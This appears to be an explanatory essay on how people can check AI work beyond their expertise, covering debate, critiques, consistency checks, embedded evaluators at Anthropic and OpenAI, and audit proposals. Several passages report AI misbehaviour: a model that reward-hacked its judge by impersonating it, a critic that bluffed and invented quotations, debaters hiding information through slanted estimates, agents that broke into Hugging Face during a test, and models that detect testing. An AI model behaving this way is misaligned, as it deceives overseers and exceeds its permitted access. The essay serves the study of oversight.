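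Dratsch has suggested that people will resist wrong advice better if they feel accountable for their decisions, RSNA reports, but his experiment didn't test this. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing it when they offered some of their radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accurate estimates. The bonus didn't significantly change the effect of the AI. A bonus is a weak substitute for having to defend a diagnosis to a colleague or a court, so the question remains open. But if a radiologist doesn't realise that she is counting the same evidence twice, a stronger incentive won't help her notice.

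### Giving the whole case to one or the other

If people combine their own judgement with a machine's so badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate what would happen if each X-ray went to the software alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the software, depending on the software's estimate. The best assignment depends on the cost of missing a disease. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the software would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss were extremely costly, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they would do better without seeing the software's estimate.

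Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate assignment reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 of the $10 it costs to have a radiologist read a case. Showing radiologists the software's estimates never produced as large a benefit. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best assignment would have them work with the software on many more cases.

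These gains are hypothetical, because no hospital in the experiment worked this way. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones that were difficult for the software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about sorting mammograms, since a list with more cancers than usual may subconsciously change a radiologist's threshold for recalling a woman. The calculation also dealt with one condition at a time, but an X-ray can show several.

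MASAI comes closest to testing such a rule in practice. It used a score to set how much human attention each mammogram got, and it cut the number of readings by almost half without a detectable loss. It was more cautious than the calculated assignment, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

Setting a rule like this requires knowing how accurate the software is at each score. A screening programme can measure that using biopsies and cancers that appear later. Agarwal and colleagues could only compare the software with their five specialists, so if it correctly detected something that most of them had missed, the calculation counted that as an error.

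## Controlled experiments: weaker judges checking stronger AI systems

Researchers who study scalable oversight choose questions whose answers they know, so they don't have to rely on specialists' opinions. They give the questions to a judge who doesn't know the answers and is weaker than the AI in some way. The judge may be a layperson facing a technical question or someone who hasn't read a text that the AI has read, but is often a smaller AI model. The researchers then measure whether a procedure brings the judge closer to the correct answers.

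In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, the single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Debate is worth the extra work only if judges do better with it than they do alone or with one adviser.

### Early debates about hidden texts

The first experiments used reading comprehension questions. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer questions about a long story. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters quote from a story that the judges could not see. The judges were right 84% of the time, versus 74% with a single adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI debaters, and judges were more accurate when the debaters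 were more persuasive.

Hiding the text from the judge is an unusual handicap, because a debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence, which the judge can understand as well as anyone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested weaker models as judges with the same information as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The early successes therefore show mainly that debate can supply evidence the judge lacks. They give less reason to think that debate helps a judge who has the evidence but can't assess it.

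### People who already have an opinion

Later experiments tested judges with beliefs of their own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer from two options.

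| Experiment | Help from AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate partly because the adviser was wrong so often. Detailed results from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they had responded in the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have done better with it than with a debate. But someone supervising a more capable system may not know how often it is right. Judges who started with the correct answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued against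 it.

Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than its 16-point improvement suggests. The people who saw debates started below 50%, so some of them could have improved by giving up a false belief and guessing. Judging from the percentages, about 90 people judged debates and 80 heard a single adviser. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. When several people's answers were combined, with more weight for those who felt more confident, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

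In these debates both sides argued in much the same style, but in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) one side used unfair tricks. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and the researchers had one of them add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or keep returning to a fact it had presented early on. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of the judges could identify which side had used a trick.

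The researchers kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen trick might sway judges less. But training a debater to win would select for successful tricks in much the same way.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may reflect differences between the stories rather than a serious flaw in debate. There were only four stories, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier than the two in which it spoke second.

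### When the judge is another model

Developers often use one model to judge another, but model judges have benefited less consistently from debate than people have. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could help them only a little.

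Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to start from true or false beliefs, were no more accurate than panels of three. When the copies discussed a case, they also tended to adopt the majority's answer. In three-judge panels, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

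Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, then a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, which in this experiment defended its own answer. This makes the comparison fairer, because the adviser never had to argue for an answer it thought wrong. The researchers scored each judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

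In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This drop resembles automation bias in radiologists, except that here one machine defers to another.

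Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. Five pairs are little evidence for a general rule, and comparing a critic with a judge requires questions with known answers. The advice is still useful because a developer can run this test on solved problems before using the same models on unsolved ones.

### Training a model to win over its judge

A judge's task is harder when the AI has trained against that judge for a long time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

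Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers that were actually correct. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. A gain of two percentage points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

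The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote at such length that the judge sided with it on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

The researchers also trained critics using the correct answers. A critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. An AI can therefore identify a wrong answer and still have difficulty convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong.

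### Critiques without a debate

AI-written critiques can also help people find flaws when no one argues against the critic. William Saunders and colleagues found this for summaries in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues found it for computer code in 2024, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote better critiques, but that their own work was harder to criticise.

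More recently, Elasky and colleagues found that one critique helped judges about as much as a whole debate. In the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw only the opening statements or the rebuttals as well. Debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. This result concerns judging finished work, but in the mathematics training, an extra round did help when the judge was weak.

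Evidence from scientific peer review is mostly opinion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people about AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. On average, they thought the AI reviews were better than human ones at finding technical errors but also more likely to contain errors and to overstress minor points. About half thought the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and some credited the AI with valid objections that every human reviewer had missed. Neither set of opinions shows how many errors everyone missed.

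### Catching a system contradicting itself

A checker who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. Mathematicians do this when they compare a new theorem with known results. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to AI. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

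Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 random positions of this kind. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180. An amateur could tell that Leela had made a serious mistake in each of those 180 positions without knowing the correct rating. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

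The same approach can measure how inconsistent forecasts are. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will bet at those odds. A trader can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the first party wins and one that pays $1 if the second does. He collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because only one party can win, so he is guaranteed a profit of at least 20 cents.

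Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a refined version of this bet, in which prices move as the trader buys and sells. They measured inconsistency by the profit he can guarantee. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, which should add up to 1, the measure is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% are 10 percentage points out and score about 0.01, the level at which the researchers counted a failure. Forecasts of 1% and 89% are out by the same amount but score nearly 0.06, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more to a gambler than the difference between 40% and 50%.

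The researchers then compared these scores with how the events turned out. Models that gave more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. For some checks, such as whether conditional probabilities fitted together, the correlation was above 0.9, while others were little use. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks, the model did not become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. A forecaster could also pass the check on opposites by answering 50% every time. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign as long as nobody trains the system to pass the checks.

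### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers choose one specialist at random and ask her whether the correct answer is in her field. If she says yes, they know the answer, and if she says no, they have ruled out one option.

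Among the questions where a specialist said no, let q be the share in which the AI had not chosen the option she ruled out. Let A be the AI's accuracy. A correct AI answer always survives, provided the specialists make no mistakes. If the AI is wrong, the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the K − 1 wrong options, so she catches the AI's mistake with probability 1/(K − 1). This gives

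1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), or A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, suppose 400 questions have four options each, and specialists have ruled out one option per question without needing to know the right answer. If they ruled out the AI's answer on 40 questions, q is 90% and the AI's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

The method needs many more judgements than an ordinary test. Matching the precision of an estimate from n full answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. Matching 100 full answers therefore takes about 386 rejections with four options and 70% accuracy, and 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

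Using rejections alone, the researchers estimated one model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions at 90.6%, close to the 92.7% they got by using every correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the figures were 41.1% and 44.2%. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the estimate from rejections was 10.8%, with a typical error of about 16 percentage points. Combining rejections with some full answers gave steadier results. The researchers also used rejections as a signal to improve AI systems automatically, and the improved systems outperformed several hand-designed ones.

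Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real specialists would be wrong. If specialists mistakenly ruled out one in ten of the correct answers put to them, an AI that was always right would appear only about 90% accurate on questions with four options. The method also depends on choosing the specialist at random. If specialists could pick their own questions, they might choose those with the most obviously wrong options, and the formula would no longer hold.

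### Questions that already have answers

Any test that relies on human answers would mark down an AI for knowing better than the specialists, as with the chest X-ray software. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who has grandmasters grade the moves of chess programs. This would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s the grandmasters would have started to mark good moves as mistakes.

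Researchers can answer part of this objection by using standards that don't depend on human opinion. A chess program can play against other programs, a patient's later diagnosis can show whether the AI was right, and a proof assistant can check the proof of a theorem that nobody could have proved unaided. The judge doesn't need to know the answer, and the experimenters need it only afterwards. But these standards don't help with work such as choosing a research strategy, which may never have a clear outcome.

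The experiment may also misrepresent the gap between a human judge and a superhuman AI. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their two models had similar designs and training, so a person might fail in different ways than the weaker model did. They reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, as in the experiment. That is a fair point about how developers might train AI, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the first judge in the chain.

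Carro and colleagues note that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because answering them required long reasoning. Their debates therefore did not test the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, where the honest side knows the other side has made a mistake but can't find it.

### Misleading with true statements

Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may form a false impression of something else. Suppose an AI debater correctly argues that a medicine is safe, but the only facts it mentions about a rival product are true ones that make it look dangerous. The other debater has no reason to object, because the rival's safety doesn't affect who wins.

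Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied this freedom mathematically. In their model, a debater estimates a probability at each step of a computation, and the judge rejects an estimate only if it is too far from the truth. The debater can therefore slant its estimates slightly, without losing, to convey information unrelated to the question. Each slant may be tiny, but the information can build up in proportion to the number of rounds.

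Their partial remedy is to have the opponent look for small errors that persist in one direction over many rounds. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time will usually look fair after 100 tosses but not after 100,000. This check limits one way of slanting numbers but gives the judge more work. It would not catch an AI that chose its facts selectively, as in the medicine example. Holland and colleagues did not test their theory on people, so it shows that the loophole exists but not how much harm it would do.

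### Persuasive arguments for false claims

AI can also persuade people better than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and people competed to change the views of nearly 7,000 participants in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the political issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, relative to a neutral conversation.

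The AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

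A convincing case from a skilled AI is therefore weak evidence that the case is correct. The COVID-19 experiment gives a rough idea of how weak. When the single adviser disagreed with a judge, it changed the judge's mind 74.7% of the time when the adviser was right and 50.7% of the time when it was wrong. By Goldman's formula, being persuaded should multiply the judge's odds that the adviser is right by only about 1.5, which would take her from even odds to about 60% confidence.

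Supporters of debate can reply that the AI in the persuasion study had no opponent, and that the participants were judging policies, which often have no right answer. An equally persuasive opponent should cancel some of the AI's advantage, but probably not all of it, since rhetorical tricks still worked in the detective-story experiment when an opponent could respond. Limiting the length of arguments is a more promising defence, as it removed the AI's edge over the coached debaters and stopped the mathematics critic from overwhelming its judge. But Kenton and colleagues warn that a short limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

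## Early attempts to apply professional checking to AI work

Kenton and colleagues could tell when a model was fooling its judge because they had the correct answers. An AI company testing whether an unreleased model is dangerous has no correct answers to compare against, and outsiders have mostly had to trust the company's reported result. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. During the same period, engineers and cryptographers applied their own fields' methods to AI-written proofs.

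### In practice: evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that such late tests could not have caught some recent incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the problem had arisen much earlier in development. A model may also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did during emissions tests.

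Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company's examples, which are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted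 material.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, the bank can't choose or remove them, and their agency can order it to change. METR has none of these powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it is not independent enough, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify them.

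Legal powers would help METR, but they don't guarantee success. The OCC had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan in 2012, and they did not prevent the bank's $6 billion loss on credit derivatives.

### What METR was able to publish

METR's reviews answer some of the doubts about its independence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests. The PCAOB's inspectors criticize audits in a similar way.

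METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR would probably have left out the second finding if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

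The same day, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

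Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it might speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in its earlier pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it.

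METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had warned against this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks outsiders should only have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge their work, and a company gains less by picking a friendly evaluator.

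A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Bank examiners also keep their findings secret, but they report them to an agency that can act on them. METR cannot compel anyone to act on the evidence it has seen, and the committee, which can at least press the government to act, has not seen that evidence.

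### In practice: narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-level access in September, but the company's pilots are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They work within agreed scopes and publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

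Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and use inside the company. Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits of its access publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Bank supervisors do something similar when they examine a bank's validators instead of its models.

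NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily. Neither pilot had had time to finish by early December.

The agreed scopes may matter more than the shorter visits. Unlike the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects, OpenAI negotiated in advance what each team would study. A problem outside those areas could go unexamined unless both sides agree to widen the scope. Results from different teams may also be hard to compare. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said inconsistent methods can make evaluators' results hard to compare. She added that repeating a test may require access to the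 model's weights, the numbers set by training.

### In practice: security proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying the kernel of the seL4 operating system, for example, took 20 person-years.

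The project borrows from mathematicians who use proof assistants. Their method worked for the Riemann hypothesis because many people had agreed on a short formal statement before anyone had a proof. Memory safety, a common security property, comes close to meeting that condition. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use, and an engineer can state this without knowing what the program is for.

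The proofs cover less than the phrase "verified library" suggests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a proof about single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, built from a library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that these programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or programs that use the library in other ways. For example, a program that stores lengths as 32-bit numbers can record a 4-gigabyte input as empty, and a proof limited to inputs of a few kilobytes would not cover that case.

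Two famous bugs from 2014 show what a proof of memory safety can and can't rule out. Heartbleed let attackers read secrets from a server's memory by asking it to return more data than they had sent. A proof of memory safety that covered such requests would have ruled it out. The other bug, "goto fail", was a duplicated line in Apple's software that made devices skip part of the check on a website's identity. The line caused no memory error, so the software could still have been proved memory-safe. To catch the bug, someone would have had to write down what the identity check was supposed to do.

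In some cases Claude patched bugs in a library before proving anything about it, so the proof does not protect anyone who still runs the old version.

### In practice: a panel on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack. Lean checked the proofs. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

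Cryptographers often check an attack by running it. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a US standard, by recovering a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Nobody can run the new attack at full scale without a large quantum computer, so the machine-checked proof had to take the place of a demonstration.

Such a proof doesn't settle whether a particular key is safe. A quasi-polynomial algorithm might need 2 to the power c × (log₂ n)² steps, where n is the size of the lattice and c is a constant. If n is 256, that is 2^64 steps when c is 1, which may be feasible, but 2^256 when c is 4, which is not. The US standards also use structured lattices, so someone had to work out whether the algorithm applied to them.

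The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, addressed these questions in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods. NIST, the agency that sets the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

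The panel did what journals ask of a senior referee, who judges what a result means while someone else checks it. This division of labour works if the proof is right and the specialists have time to study its consequences. Both conditions seem to have held here, because the panel did not have to search thousands of lines for a mistake. But Lean could not check the panel's advice or its forecast that the attack will improve, and NIST was assessing its own standards.

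### Proposed: people review the decisions, machines check the changes

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for ordinary software. People would approve the decisions and contracts behind a program, such as which team owns a piece of data and what unit it is in. Automatic checks would then compare every change with those records.

A simple model shows why reading the code may not be enough. Suppose each change relies on five recorded facts, and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date. About 23% of changes then rest on at least one outdated fact. Reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the affected ones. If AI agents make 100 changes a week, four or five affected changes go undetected. If the agents make 1,000, about 208 do. An automatic check that covered all 1,000 and caught 90% of the affected changes would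 miss about 23.

Gholinejad chose these rates to illustrate the argument, so the 90% is an assumption. Gholinejad has built a tool, OSTEON, on this plan but reports no measured effect. In the current version, the AI agent itself does the review against the records, so a mistake in its reasoning could also get through the review.

The records may not be reliable either. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public code repositories on GitHub, and about half had a file written to brief AI agents on the project. In the median file that named locations in the code, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist. These broken references show that people don't keep the files up to date, though a broken reference doesn't necessarily make an instruction wrong.

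Mathematicians can rely on a short statement such as the Riemann hypothesis partly because its meaning stays the same. A software project's requirements change, and some are agreed on but never written down. The proposal therefore looks most promising for lasting requirements that many programs share, such as memory safety.

### Proposed: oral examinations for AI-written work

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would test the people responsible for AI-written work instead of the work itself. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and call in the responsible staff at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff would explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to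 answer questions.

At least one person would have to understand each important aspect of the work. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the industry doesn't know. If the auditors found a serious gap, the company would pause any release that depended on the work until staff closed it. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, which should reduce the temptation to cheat.

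Auditors would pick some of the work at random. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%. Both figures assume auditors can always tell understanding from a rehearsed answer.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 open-source code repositories. They compared early 2024, when they detected no use of AI, with the nine months to June 2026. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. But reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines of code on those changes as in early 2024, and 36% as many on changes that showed signs of AI. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share of changes that received a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it fell less in repositories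 that were active throughout.

The drop in comments per line may reflect the growing volume of code rather than carelessness by reviewers. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in 2024. If reviewers had written as many comments on each contributor's work as before, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the earlier rate. Each line still gets less human attention, which is the danger Bodkin and colleagues have in mind, but the figures don't show how much reviewers understand. AI companies may also differ from open-source projects. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

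The idea has some experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They also cite a 2026 randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI assistance left developers with a poorer understanding of a programming library they were learning.

The proposal borrows from thesis defences and from licensing examinations for pilots and nuclear operators. Those examinations work partly because the examiner knows the subject at least as well as the candidate. An expert auditor with time to prepare could still reach that level for most AI-written code. The examinations also work because the theory behind a reactor or an aircraft is well understood. The theory behind AI models is much less well understood, so the proposal excludes questions about their inner workings.

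Neither condition would hold for work beyond human understanding. Alpöge, for example, would probably have failed a comprehension audit on the Riemann proof, although the theorem is correct. Bodkin and colleagues would accept that some correct work fails, because they think people should have to understand AI research until someone makes a strong case that safety doesn't require it. Their audits would limit how far AI research could go beyond what people understand, but would not verify the research that did. Nobody has tried the audits yet, and the suggested pilot would not require the company to stop any work.

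### Proposed: levels of assurance and an inspector for the auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) borrow from financial auditing and define four levels of assurance, so that outsiders know how much to rely on an audit of an AI company. At level 1, which the researchers regarded as the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic had some of the access that level 2 requires but addressed a much narrower question.

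They also want an audit's findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. A financial auditor examines a year that has already ended, but an AI company can change a model within days of an audit.

Financial auditors can also check a company's accounts against detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, but AI safety has no equivalent. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. A high level of assurance would mean little if the claim were vague. For now she would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, than certify companies' claims.

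Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body might have helped with METR's redacted report if it had the right to read the evidence withheld from the public. But the argument over the PCAOB's 2025 results shows that people will also question the inspector's independence when politicians can replace its board.

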